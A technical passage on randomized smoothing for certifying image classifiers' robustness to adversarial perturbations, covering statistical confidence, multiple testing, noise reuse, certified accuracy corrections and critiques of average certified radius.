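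Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, reduces the drop. When pA is above α^(1/n), the Clopper–Pearson bound is overcautious because it has no chance of being too high, although α permits a 0.1% chance. To use that 0.1%, Voráček draws a random number W between 0 and 1 and, after a unanimous vote, uses (α/W)^(1/n) as the bound. In the example, a W of 0.5 raises the radius only from 1.91 to 1.92, and a W of 0.01 raises it to 2.04. The guarantee is still valid, but two runs with identical votes return different radii.

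### Choosing the noise level

A higher σ raises the largest radius that can be certified but makes the votes less reliable. The σ = 0.5 classifier above gets 57% of clean ImageNet images right, compared with 44% for σ = 1. The method's best-known result, 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, uses σ = 0.25.

The theorem holds for any f, but the radius is useful only if f still classifies its inputs correctly under noise. With σ = 0.5 and pixel values from 0 to 1, the noise on a 224 × 224 colour image has a length of about 194, while the perturbations that smoothing certifies have a length of about 1. Networks therefore need noisy images in their training data. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) smoothed ImageNet classifiers at σ = 0.5. The smoothed classifier's accuracy was 56.5% after training with noise and 0.4% without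 it.

### What the radius covers

The certificate applies to g, but f may be fragile at the same input or even disagree with g there. A one-dimensional example adapted from Cohen and colleagues shows such a disagreement. Let f return −1 between −0.613 and 0.613 and +1 everywhere else, and let σ = 1. At x = 0, f returns −1, but 54% of the noisy copies fall outside the interval, so g returns +1.

The same example shows that R can be far smaller than the true radius. The share of noisy copies that fall inside the interval is largest when the input is 0, so g returns +1 everywhere and its true radius at 0 is infinite. The formula gives only R = Φ⁻¹(0.54) ≈ 0.1.

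Cohen and colleagues prove that the theorem is tight in the sense that nobody can certify a larger radius from pA and pB alone. For any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with the same two probabilities, namely the half-space from the proof, makes g change its answer. If f is a linear classifier with two classes, R is the exact distance to g's boundary. For a neural network, R is just a lower bound, and a larger certificate needs more information about f. For example, *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) derives a larger radius by also assuming a limit on how fast the base network's output can change.

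A deployed system can't evaluate g exactly either. Cohen and colleagues give PREDICT, an algorithm that needs less computation. It takes a small vote among noisy copies of the input and abstains if the top two classes are too close. The chance that it returns a class other than g(x) is at most α. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can't change g's answer but can push A's share of the votes to just over one half, and then PREDICT will often abstain. So the certificate doesn't guarantee that the system will answer.

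The certificate from Gaussian noise is also specific to the ℓ2 norm. On a 224 × 224 colour image, changing every value by 1/255 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.52, which lies outside a ball of radius 1.14. Other noise distributions suit other norms. Voráček mentions uniform noise for the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes.

Finally, the proof compares two noise distributions of equal width, so σ must be the same at x and at every point of the ball. A system that picks σ separately for each input must therefore prove that its choice is constant across the ball. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) gives the corrected theorem, which lets σ vary between inputs if it is constant within the certified region. This requires a second certificate showing that σ is constant there, and the failure probabilities of the two certificates add up.

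### The cost, and sampling less

Smoothing takes 100,100 runs of the network per input, against about two for interval propagation. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for each ImageNet image on one graphics card. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate that 50,000 ImageNet images would take over 1,500 GPU-hours at that speed. Small devices are much slower. Lin and colleagues measured 691 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on a Raspberry Pi 4, even with a network designed to be small.

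The simplest way to use fewer copies is to accept a smaller radius. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, found that using 10 to 100 times fewer copies commonly shrinks the radius by only about 20% at the same confidence. The table above is consistent with this. Going from 100,000 copies to 1,000 reduces the radius by 14% at 99% agreement and by 35% with unanimous votes, so the reduction is greatest for the inputs with the largest radii.

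Lowering α also takes relatively little extra computation. Hu and colleagues argue that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% rules out smoothing for security-critical uses, and that a lower rate would take significantly more noisy copies. But the ceiling depends on α and n only through ln(1/α)/n, so cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million takes twice as many copies to keep the same ceiling. In the case with 99,000 votes, making that cut without adding copies lowers the radius by only 0.01. No number of copies brings α to zero, however, so their objection in principle stands.

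If the user only wants to know whether an input is robust at one chosen radius, the answer is often clear after a few hundred of the 100,000 copies have been classified. CERTIFY can't stop early, though, because its bound is valid only for a single check after a fixed number of votes. Checking after every vote and stopping when the count is favourable gives many chances to be wrong.

Voráček solves this with confidence sequences. A confidence sequence gives a range for pA after every vote, and with probability at least 1 − α all of the ranges contain the true value at once. The user can then stop at any time. Voráček builds them in two ways:

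- **Splitting α.** The procedure recomputes the range only after 2, 4, 8 and so on votes. The k-th range may fail with probability α/(k(k + 1)), and these shares add up to α however long the sampling goes on.
- **Betting.** For each candidate value p, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets on every vote at odds that would be fair if pA were p. If p is the true value, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The procedure therefore discards p once the wealth reaches 1,000. The stakes depend only on the votes so far, so one series of bets serves every p.

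To certify radius 1 at σ = 0.5, the procedure must rule out every value of p up to Φ(2), or 97.7%. If all the votes agree, the betting version needs about 460 votes to do this. A test with a fixed number of votes would need about 300, but the user would have to know beforehand that 300 were enough.

On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, the betting version needed an average of 531 votes to decide robustness at radius 0.5 and 2,130 at radius 2. An earlier scheme with four fixed stages, by Miklós Horváth and coauthors, needed 1,976 and 4,623 at the same radii. The averages depend on the network, and a retrained network needed 2,206 and 3,932 with betting. Inputs whose true radius is close to the chosen radius still take many votes. The procedure also gives only a yes or no at the chosen radius, because it stops before it could certify a larger one.

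Lin and colleagues found that betting reduced the time per image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet, while certified accuracy stayed within about half a point. Betting seems to be the best default for certifying at a fixed radius, since it gives the same kind of guarantee as CERTIFY with much less computation.

### Getting more from the same votes

CERTIFY sets pB to 1 − pA, which overestimates pB when the remaining votes are spread over many classes. If pA = 0.45 and pB = 0.10, CERTIFY abstains, but the full formula gives a radius of 0.29 at σ = 0.5. In one test at σ = 1, Voráček found that bounding pB separately raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61.

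Delattre and colleagues report an error in how Voráček divides α between the two bounds, and give a counterexample. They instead divide α equally among the bounds for all classes, which is valid even though the vote counts depend on each other. On ImageNet this would split α 1,000 ways, so they first use a small sample to merge the rarely chosen classes into one group, and then divide α by the number of groups.

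### Replacing the votes with a prediction

Several methods from 2026 skip most of the sampling for each new input. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict pA from the clean image in a single run. They compare its predictions with sampled values on a separate set of images, and subtract a fixed margin so that most predictions do not overestimate pA. Certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of smoothing with 10,000 copies. Preparation takes a lot of compute, so the method uses less in total than that version of smoothing only after about 50,000 to 100,000 inputs, or about 200,000 compared with adaptive sampling. Their main comparison allows every method a failure probability of 25% instead of the usual 0.1%.

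Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the certificate with a test that takes less computation. They calibrate it so that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs pass even though an attacker has changed the prediction. With 50 model runs to find the label and one for the test, 56.11% of ImageNet images passed at radius 0.14, while smoothing with 2,000 runs certified 70.06%. Running the full certificate only on the rejected images raised the total to 72.35%, using 829 runs on average.

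Both methods are faster than CERTIFY, but they don't keep its 99.9% confidence for each individual input. Their guarantees are marginal, meaning they hold on average over inputs drawn from the same distribution as the calibration data.

Lin and colleagues go further and claim certificates for g itself without running f on noisy copies. They approximate the network by a linear function near x, derive an approximate distribution of its outputs under noise, and sample from it. This takes 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. But because the votes come from the approximation, the binomial bound applies to the approximation's class probability, not f's, and their theorem on the approximation error doesn't give a correction to the radius.

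Their own results suggest that the approximation's error is large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, ordinary smoothing at σ = 0.5 gives g an accuracy of 8.4%. The approximation gives 85.4%, with a certified accuracy of 75.2% at radius 1. The 8.4% and 85.4% can't both be the accuracy of the same g, and only the 8.4% comes from running the network on noisy images.

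## What the probabilities in randomized smoothing refer to

CERTIFY normally runs with α = 0.001, so a smoothing certificate comes with a confidence of 99.9%. That figure describes only one of the four sources of randomness in a smoothing experiment. Here is what varies in each, for an already trained network f:

| What varies at random | What stays fixed | The number that belongs to it |
|---|---|---|
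| The noise η in the definition of g | x, f and σ | pA, the top class's share over all possible noise |
| The n noisy copies in one run of CERTIFY | x, f, σ and pA | α, the limit on the chance of a false certificate |
| The m inputs in a test set | g and the distribution D | β, the chance that a bound computed from the test set is wrong |
| One future input | g and D | population certified accuracy |

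The classifier sign(x) with σ = 0.5 shows all four. At x = 1.2, pA is a fixed probability, 99.2%. Cohen and colleagues describe the class probabilities as fixed but unknown, and say that only the vote counts are random. The prediction g(1.2) and its true radius of 1.2 are therefore fixed too.

A typical run of CERTIFY with 100,000 noisy copies at x = 1.2 returns a radius of about 1.18, and the radius varies slightly between runs. With probability at most α, the votes are favourable enough to push the radius above 1.2, which makes the certificate false.

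The last two sources of randomness are the draw of a future input and the draw of the test set. In the example, a future input is correctly classified and robust at radius 0.5 with probability 93.3%. A test set of 1,000 inputs would usually contain between 917 and 949 such inputs.

### What α promises

Cohen and colleagues guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α over the randomness in CERTIFY, if CERTIFY returns a class and a radius R, then g returns that class everywhere within R of the input. The probability applies to the whole if-then statement, which is also true whenever CERTIFY abstains. So if g is not robust at radius r at some input, CERTIFY certifies r there with probability at most α. Li, Xie and Li (2020) use this property to define probabilistic verification in *SoK*, and also require the randomness to be independent of the input.

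The guarantee can hold even when fewer than 99.9% of inputs are robust. If every input were at 0.3, where the true radius of sign(x) is 0.3, none would be robust at radius 0.5. The guarantee would still hold because CERTIFY would almost never return a radius that large.

Once the run is over, nothing random is left, and g either is or isn't robust at the certified radius, so it is also wrong to say that a given certificate is true with probability 99.9%. Voráček notes that confidence intervals give no guarantee after the fact for any individual estimate. Papers often blur this. For example, *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) describes its setting as "each certificate holds with probability 99.9%", and it also sets α to 0.01, which corresponds to 99%. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, write that if CERTIFY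 returns a radius, the guarantee holds with probability 1 − α. That wording makes the probability conditional on CERTIFY returning a radius, which turns it into a claim about the certificates that CERTIFY issues.

### How many certificates can be false

The share of certificates that are false depends on how many inputs are robust. Suppose g is robust at radius r on only 10 of 1,000 inputs. CERTIFY may falsely certify each of the other 990 with probability up to 0.001, so the expected number of false certificates is up to 0.99. If it also certifies all ten robust inputs, up to about 9% of the certificates are false. If it certifies only five of them, up to about 17% are false.

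| Robust inputs out of 1,000 | Expected false certificates, at most | Share of certificates that are false, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 0.99 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.999 | 50% |

(The last column assumes that CERTIFY certifies every robust input.)

α is 0.001 in every row. The problem is therefore worst at large radii, where few inputs are robust. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the σ = 0.5 classifier of Cohen and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 8% at radius 1.5. That is about 800 certificates, of which up to ten could be false in expectation.

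These are upper limits, and the actual numbers are probably much lower. The chance of wrongly certifying a non-robust input reaches the 0.1% limit only if its pA is almost exactly at the threshold. To certify radius 1 at σ = 0.5, the lower bound on pA must exceed 97.7%. For an input with pA = 97.6%, the formula gives a radius of 0.989, and CERTIFY would certify it at radius 1 only about once in a hundred million runs. The formula also understates the true radius of most neural networks, so even an overestimate of pA often gives a true certificate. But nobody can count the borderline inputs in a data set without knowing pA exactly, so a guarantee has to use the upper limit.

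### Certifying many inputs

Suppose each of m certificates has probability at most α of being false. Fischer and colleagues point out that, by the union bound, the chance of at least one false certificate is then at most mα, or 1 if mα is larger. With 10,000 inputs and α = 0.001, mα is 10, so the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing. If all 10,000 inputs were borderline and the noise were sampled independently for each, at least one false certificate would be almost certain.

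Running each of m certificates at level α/m keeps the probability that any of them is false to at most α. For 10,000 inputs and α = 0.001, each certificate is allowed a failure probability of one in ten million, and every certificate in the batch is true with probability at least 99.9%.

Lowering α reduces the certified radius only slightly, as the previous section showed. With 100,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.5, the maximum radius falls from about 1.9 to 1.8, and using about 233,000 copies would restore it. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy on ImageNet was not very sensitive to α.

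Dividing α evenly among the tests shrinks the certified radius more when there are few noisy copies or very many tests. Fischer and colleagues certify image segmentation, where the network labels every pixel and each label needs its own test. For a million pixels and an overall level of 0.001, each test gets a billionth. With 100 copies, a unanimous vote and σ = 0.5, the radius then falls from 0.75 to 0.44. They argue that an even split takes too much computation, because the method needs many more copies to avoid abstaining. They let the model abstain on pixels where the votes are unstable, and they limit the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of making any false claim across all the pixels. One way to limit it is Holm's method, which tests the strongest of m results at level α/m, the next at α/(m − 1) and so on. It certifies at least as many pixels as an even split.

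If the number of inputs to a deployed system isn't known in advance, the k-th input can be given a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)), the schedule Voráček uses for repeated checks on one input. At the 10,000th input, the maximum radius would be about 1.74.

### Rerunning until it works

Suppose g falls just short of robustness at radius r, and CERTIFY correctly declines to certify r. Each new run with fresh noise has up to a 0.1% chance of wrongly certifying it. The chance that at least one run does so is up to 9.5% after 100 runs and up to about 50% after 700. Reporting only the successful run with α = 0.001 therefore greatly understates the failure probability of the whole procedure.

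Drawing more copies because the first 100,000 weren't enough is the same mistake. Voráček explains that the first test has already used the whole allowed failure probability α, which leaves none for another test. The solution is to plan the attempts in advance and divide α among them. In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) try to certify a chosen radius in stages, using more copies each time. In Voráček's account, the stages use 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 copies, and each may fail with probability α/4. Confidence sequences, described in the previous section, remove the need to fix the number of attempts in advance.

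### Choosing σ after seeing the result

Running CERTIFY at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1 on one input and keeping the largest radius gives three chances of error. Running each at α/3 would fix this. The bigger problem is that each σ defines a different smoothed classifier. A system that picks the best σ for each input is a fourth classifier, and none of the three certificates covers it, because the σ it picks may change within the certified ball.

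Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, showed that earlier methods for adapting σ to the input lacked a valid guarantee, and calculated how little σ may vary. For a CIFAR-10 image with pA = 0.999 at σ = 0.5, the certified radius with constant σ is 1.55. If the system uses a σ below 0.477 at some neighbouring input, this kind of proof can't cover that neighbour, however close it is. On ImageNet, a drop in σ of just 0.6% is enough to cause the same failure.

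A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so noise with σ = 0.5 almost always has a length within about 1 of 27.7. At σ = 0.477, the typical length is 26.4. A base classifier could return class A on the longer noise vectors and B on the shorter ones, so one could infer almost nothing about the votes at one noise level from the votes at the other.

Some methods adapt the noise to the input and still give a valid certificate. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* certifies a radius around x within which σ is constant, and reports the smaller of that radius and the one certified for the classification. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) combines several smoothed classifiers, each with its own fixed σ, and passes an input to the next one when a classifier abstains.

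Choosing a single σ for all inputs is valid, but using the test results to choose it causes a different error. Cohen and colleagues' best-known table lists the best σ for each radius. Each figure is right for its own classifier, but no single classifier achieves them all. The one that does best at radius 0.5 can't certify any input at radius 1. The best classifier's measured accuracy is also likely to be partly luck. If three classifiers each had a population certified accuracy of 40% and independent results on 500 images, the best result would overstate its classifier's accuracy by about 1.9 percentage points on average. Testing them on the same images reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. The bias comes from the random draw of the test set, so choosing σ on separate data helps but lowering α doesn't.

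### Reusing noise

CERTIFY must not reuse the votes that picked the top class to estimate its probability, for the reason given in the previous section. Reusing noise across inputs is less harmful. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, recommend drawing 100,000 noise vectors once and adding them to every image. Combined with their sampling method, this reduces the time per ImageNet image from 129 to 8.67 seconds when using 10,000 noisy copies. Each certificate still fails with probability at most α, but failures on different images are no longer independent.

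Suppose that all 10,000 inputs are the same borderline image. If each certificate uses fresh noise, up to about ten would be false. If they all share the same noise, there is up to a 0.1% chance that all 10,000 are false, and otherwise none are. The expected number of false certificates is still at most ten, and the union bound still holds because it doesn't require independence. Calculations that treat the failures as independent, including Cohen and colleagues' correction to certified test accuracy, don't apply when the noise is shared.

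Reused noise is more dangerous if an attacker knows it. The attacker can try thousands of borderline inputs offline and submit one for which the stored noise overstates pA. That input gets a false certificate every time. Choosing the input this way breaks the condition that the noise be independent of the input, so a system that stores its noise must keep it secret.

Some methods reuse noise deliberately and account for the extra error. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (2023) certifies a network, stores the random seeds, and runs a modified version of the network on the same noisy copies of the input. It then bounds how often the two networks disagree. This bound has its own failure probability, which is added to that of the original certification.

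### Errors that α doesn't cover

α covers only unlucky votes. It assumes that the votes are independent draws from the right distribution and that the theorem applies to the program that is running. Voráček and Hein point out that f must not depend on earlier calls. A classifier that returned one class for its first million calls and another class afterwards would get false certificates.

Voráček and Hein show that rounding can produce false certificates on every run. Computers round the sum of a number and its noise, and the rounding leaves traces of the original number. Their one-line classifier subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds it back, and returns class 1 if the result is unchanged. Noisy copies of 210/255 passed this check essentially every time, and noisy copies of 0 only 46% of the time. The standard method certified a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, although the prediction is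 different at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images relabelled into two classes, a classifier built on the same trick has a certified accuracy of 100% at radius 3 with α = 0.001, yet every image has an adversarial example within distance 1. Rerunning the test or lowering α wouldn't expose the problem.

The repair rounds the noisy image to a fixed grid of values and samples the rounded values directly. In the one-line example, it correctly certifies only 0.6. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, certified accuracy with and without the repair differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. This suggests rounding rarely matters for networks that weren't built to exploit it, but it doesn't prove that the old certificates are correct.

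### Deterministic certificates

Deterministic methods don't sample noise, so pA and α play no role. In Li and colleagues' terms, the probability of a false positive is zero instead of small. If only 10 of 1,000 inputs are robust, a sound deterministic method certifies at most those 10. Certifying 10,000 inputs requires no union bound, and repeating a proof adds no chance of error. Someone can also run several deterministic methods on the same network and keep the largest radius, because each one proves a fact about the same classifier. The remaining risk is a faulty program, which no failure probability measures.

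Smoothing can also be deterministic if the noise takes only a few possible values, because a program can then run f on all of them. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021) uses the same pseudorandom vector every time the classifier runs. Reusing the vector doesn't invalidate the certificates, because it is part of the classifier's definition and the votes are counted exactly. Changing the random seed, and so the classifier, changed the best certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 by at most 0.65 percentage points.

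A deterministic method proves its result for each image in the test set, but the test set is still a random sample, so another one from the same distribution would give a somewhat different certified accuracy.

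## From single certificates to certified test accuracy

Papers on certified robustness rarely discuss individual certificates. They report certified test accuracy, the fraction of a test set that the classifier gets right and the method certifies at a stated radius. With randomized smoothing, producing one such number takes four steps:

1. Fix a list of test inputs with their true labels, a noise level σ and a radius r.
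2. Run CERTIFY on each input. It returns a label and a certified radius, or it abstains.
3. Mark the input 1 if the label is the true one and the radius is at least r. Otherwise mark it 0.
4. Average the marks.

Here are the results for five inputs to the classifier sign(x), with σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5. The radii are typical for 100,000 noisy copies.

| Input x | True class | Label returned | Certified radius | Mark |
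|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | +1 | +1 | 1.18 | 1 |
| 0.3 | +1 | +1 | 0.29 | 0 |
| −0.8 | +1 | −1 | 0.79 | 0 |
| −2.6 | −1 | −1 | 1.91 | 1 |
| 0.002 | +1 | abstains | none | 0 |

The certified test accuracy is 2/5, or 40%. The same five runs give the certified accuracy at any other radius, for example 60% at 0.25 and 20% at 1.5. Branch and bound tests one radius at a time, so each new radius needs new runs.

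The 40% is an average of results for single inputs. It summarizes two certificates, one for 1.2 and one for −2.6, and each is valid regardless of which other inputs are on the list. A claim about inputs outside the list needs a further argument about how the listed inputs were chosen.

### The 49% on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues reported the best-known certified accuracy, 49% on ImageNet for an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and σ = 0.25. They certified 500 images at 110 seconds each, which takes about 15 hours on one graphics card. Mangal and colleagues note that because certification takes so long, researchers typically evaluate randomized smoothing on just 1% of ImageNet's validation images.

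About 245 of the 500 images received a mark of 1. The smoothed classifier got 67% of the images right, so roughly 90 more had a correct label but a radius below 0.5. On the remaining 165 or so, CERTIFY returned a wrong label or abstained.

Certifying a radius r requires a vote share of at least Φ(r/σ) (*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, 2025). For r = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, this is Φ(2), or 97.7%. The 49% is therefore the share of images for which CERTIFY could show that the base classifier gives the right label on at least 97.7% of noisy copies.

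Cohen and colleagues call the 49% an "approximate" certified accuracy because some of the certificates may be false. The exact quantity is the fraction of the 500 images on which the smoothed classifier g really is correct and robust at radius 0.5, which is g's robust accuracy on those images. Nobody can compute it, but their Theorem 6 gives a lower bound that holds with probability at least 1 − ρ over the noise:

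robust fraction ≥ 1/(1 − α) × ( Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m) )

Y is the number of inputs marked 1, m is the number of test inputs, and ρ is the probability that the correction itself fails. The argument goes like this:

1. Divide the test set into the inputs where g is correct and robust at r (the good ones) and all the others (the bad ones). Nobody knows which inputs are which.
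2. CERTIFY wrongly marks each bad input 1 with probability at most α, so the expected number of false marks is at most α times the number of bad inputs.
3. The actual number may be higher by chance. Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent random quantities can exceed its mean, gives an upper limit that fails with probability at most ρ.
4. All the other marks belong to good inputs. The number of good inputs is therefore at least Y minus this limit, and rearranging gives the formula.

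For the ImageNet result, m = 500 and α = 0.001. With ρ = 0.001 as well, ln(1/ρ) is 6.91, and the calculation is

(0.49 − 0.001 − 0.0053 − 0.0046) / 0.999 = 0.4796

So with 99.9% confidence, g is correct and robust on at least 240 of the 500 images, or 48.0%. Bernstein's inequality is slightly loose here. If each image had a 0.1% chance of a false mark, the chance of five or more false marks would be about 0.02%. Allowing for four false marks, g is correct and robust on at least 241 images, or 48.2%.

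Cohen and colleagues found the difference negligible and left the correction out of their tables. That seems reasonable for the 49%, but with 500 images the correction is about one point at any accuracy, so it matters more at large radii, where accuracy is lower. At radius 3, it reduces their 12% to 10.9%. On all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the correction is only about 0.2 points. The theorem also requires fresh noise for every image and covers one radius at a time. Dividing ρ by the number of radii extends it to a whole curve and increases the correction only slightly, because the correction depends on ρ through its logarithm. Deterministic methods don't need this correction.

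### Undecided inputs

A mark of 0 can mean that the classifier was wrong, that an attacker could change its answer, or that the certification method couldn't establish whether an attacker could. Certified accuracy counts all three as failures, so it depends on the method as well as the classifier.

The two-unit network used earlier to compare deterministic methods is robust at both (1, 0) and (0, 0) for an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. Suppose these two inputs are the whole test set and the network labels both correctly. Interval bound propagation certifies neither input, giving a certified accuracy of 0%, while linear relaxation certifies both, giving 100%.

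The effect is smaller on real networks, but it can still distort comparisons between papers. *CTBENCH* (2024), a library and benchmark for training certifiable networks, compares incomplete and complete methods on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 and finds that the choice significantly affects certified accuracy. In smoothing, abstentions have the same effect. Bounding the runner-up's vote share separately avoids some of them, and Delattre and colleagues note that this helps most at high σ, where votes are spread over more classes.

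A branch-and-bound tool can count how many inputs it refuted and how many it left undecided. Authors should report both numbers with the certified accuracy, since only the refuted inputs are known to be vulnerable.

### Differences between classes

An average over all test inputs can also hide a class that has almost no certificates. In *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025) certified 500 CIFAR-10 test images, 50 from each class, using 100,000 noisy copies of each image. Their baselines were networks trained on noisy images and networks trained with SmoothAdv, which adds adversarial attacks to training on noisy images.

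| Training | σ | ℓ2 radius | All classes | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.25 | 0.25 | 60.0% | 32% |
| Noise | 0.25 | 0.5 | 42.8% | 20% |
| Noise | 0.5 | 0.5 | 41.4% | 14% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.5 | 0.5 | 45.4% | 12% |
| Noise | 0.5 | 1.0 | 23.4% | 2% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.5 | 1.0 | 31.0% | 2% |

With 50 images per class, each image counts for 2%. Some of the gap is chance, because the lowest of ten noisy measurements tends to be too low. If every class had a true certified accuracy of 42.8%, the lowest measured accuracy would still be around 32%. The measured value is 20%, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

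SmoothAdv raised average certified accuracy at radius 1.0 by 7.6 points, but not the worst class's accuracy. At σ = 0.5 and radius 0.12, the two training methods have nearly the same average (59.4% and 59.6%), but worst-class accuracy is 36% with noise alone and 26% with SmoothAdv.

The classes with low certified accuracy are mostly the ones that ordinary networks also misclassify most often. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) applied randomized smoothing to CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and found high certified error for cats and dogs and relatively low error for cars and ships. On clean images, an ordinary network in the same study misclassified 11.3% of cats and 1.8% of cars. Adversarial training widened that gap, raising the clean error rates to 34.8% for cats and 6.1% for cars.

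Smoothing itself can make the differences larger. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) shows that smoothing shrinks the region of inputs belonging to a class when that region is bounded. When an input is near the region's edge, many of its noisy copies land outside and are assigned to other classes. The earlier one-dimensional classifier that returned −1 only between −0.613 and 0.613 is an extreme case, because smoothing with σ = 1 removed class −1 completely.

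On CIFAR-10, Mohapatra and colleagues measured the smoothed classifier's plain accuracy for each class. It was 67% for cats and 92% for automobiles at σ = 0.12, and 22% for cats and 68% for ships at σ = 1. When they used σ = 0.5 to smooth a network trained without noise, the resulting classifier gave most images the same label. Its accuracy was 0% on more than three quarters of the classes and 98% on one.

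Jin and colleagues try to improve accuracy on the worst class with further training. They build a matrix of mistakes in which each column gives, for one true class, the fraction of inputs that the smoothed classifier assigns to each wrong label. Each column's sum is that class's error rate, and the matrix's largest singular value, multiplied by a constant, is an upper bound on the largest column sum. They therefore penalize most heavily the mistakes that increase this singular value. At σ = 0.25 and radius 0.25, certified accuracy on the worst class rose from 32% to 42%, while the average stayed at 60.0%. The gain is five images out of 50, so its exact size is uncertain, but the worst class improved at nearly every noise level and radius they tried.

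### Average certified radius

Certified accuracy has a different value at each radius. Many papers on smoothing also report the average certified radius, which is the mean of the certified radii over the test set, counting 0 for any input that the classifier gets wrong or abstains on. For the five inputs above, it is (1.18 + 0.29 + 0 + 1.91 + 0)/5, or 0.68. The average certified radius equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

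Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using the metric. Their simplest argument uses a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the same class. Every noisy copy gets the same vote, so each input of that class receives the largest radius that the number of copies allows. This maximum grows without limit as the number of copies increases, and so does the average certified radius.

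Suppose there are two equally common classes and σ = 1. Compare the constant classifier with one that is right on every input and has a vote share of 90% everywhere:

| Noisy copies per input | Constant classifier | 90% of votes on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

(The first three rows come from Sun and colleagues, and the last follows from the same formulas.)

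The ranking changes twice as the number of copies increases, although neither classifier changes. With 100,000 copies, the constant classifier ranks clearly higher, but its certified accuracy at radius 1 is 50%, compared with 100% for the other classifier.

The constant classifier is less of a problem on real benchmarks. With ten equally common classes, σ = 1 and 100,000 copies, its average certified radius is only 0.38, whereas the best value that Sun and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 at that noise level is 0.844. Matching it would take more than 10¹⁷ copies per image. (A larger σ would also do it, since noise can't change a constant answer, but papers normally compare methods at the same σ.)

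The more practical problem is that the average certified radius depends mostly on easy inputs. At σ = 1, raising one input's vote share from 99% to 99.9% adds about as much radius as raising another's from 0 to 76%. An input with less than half the votes contributes nothing, so a small improvement there doesn't change the average. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that has a high average certified radius but never learns some difficult faces.

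To see how much of the field's progress came from easy inputs, they trained networks that deliberately neglect hard images. Their method starts with ordinary noisy training and makes three changes:

- After a warm-up period, it discards every training image whose vote share is below a threshold.
- It shows the network images with large certified radii more often.
- It searches for noise that makes the network fail on images that are already easy.

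This gave the highest average certified radius on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels tested. On ImageNet it recovered 85% to 97% of the improvement that the best specialized methods had made over noisy training. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, it raised the average certified radius from 0.562 with noisy training to 0.760 and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 23.7% to 38.9%, but it lowered the smoothed classifier's accuracy on clean images from 68.7% to 59.3%.

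Published methods show the same trade-off. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 conference papers from 2020 to 2024 and found ten that used a customized model and claimed the best results. Seven of these based the claim on average certified radius and did not improve certified accuracy at every radius. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the field has made progress at large radii, and their tables support this.

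They recommend two replacements. If all methods use the same α and number of noisy copies, papers should report the best certified accuracy at each radius across several values of σ. Cohen and colleagues' best-known table does this, although no single classifier achieves all its figures. If the settings differ, papers should report the distribution of vote shares over the test set, measured with many noisy copies. One classifier is better than another under every setting if, at every threshold above one half, a larger fraction of its test inputs have vote shares above that threshold.

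That comparison often has no clear winner, because the curves cross. Noisy training is better at small radii and the specialized methods are better at large ones, so the choice depends on the radius the user cares about. Ranking methods by average certified radius makes that choice implicitly, which is probably the best reason to drop the metric.

There seems to be no published reply defending average certified radius, but people still use it. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports a state-of-the-art value of 2.886 on MNIST at σ = 1, alongside certified accuracies. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* analyses both quantities.

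### Recent certified accuracies

These are some of the strongest recent figures on common benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Norm and radius | Certified accuracy | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ2, 1.25 | 92.0% | smoothing with a diffusion denoiser |
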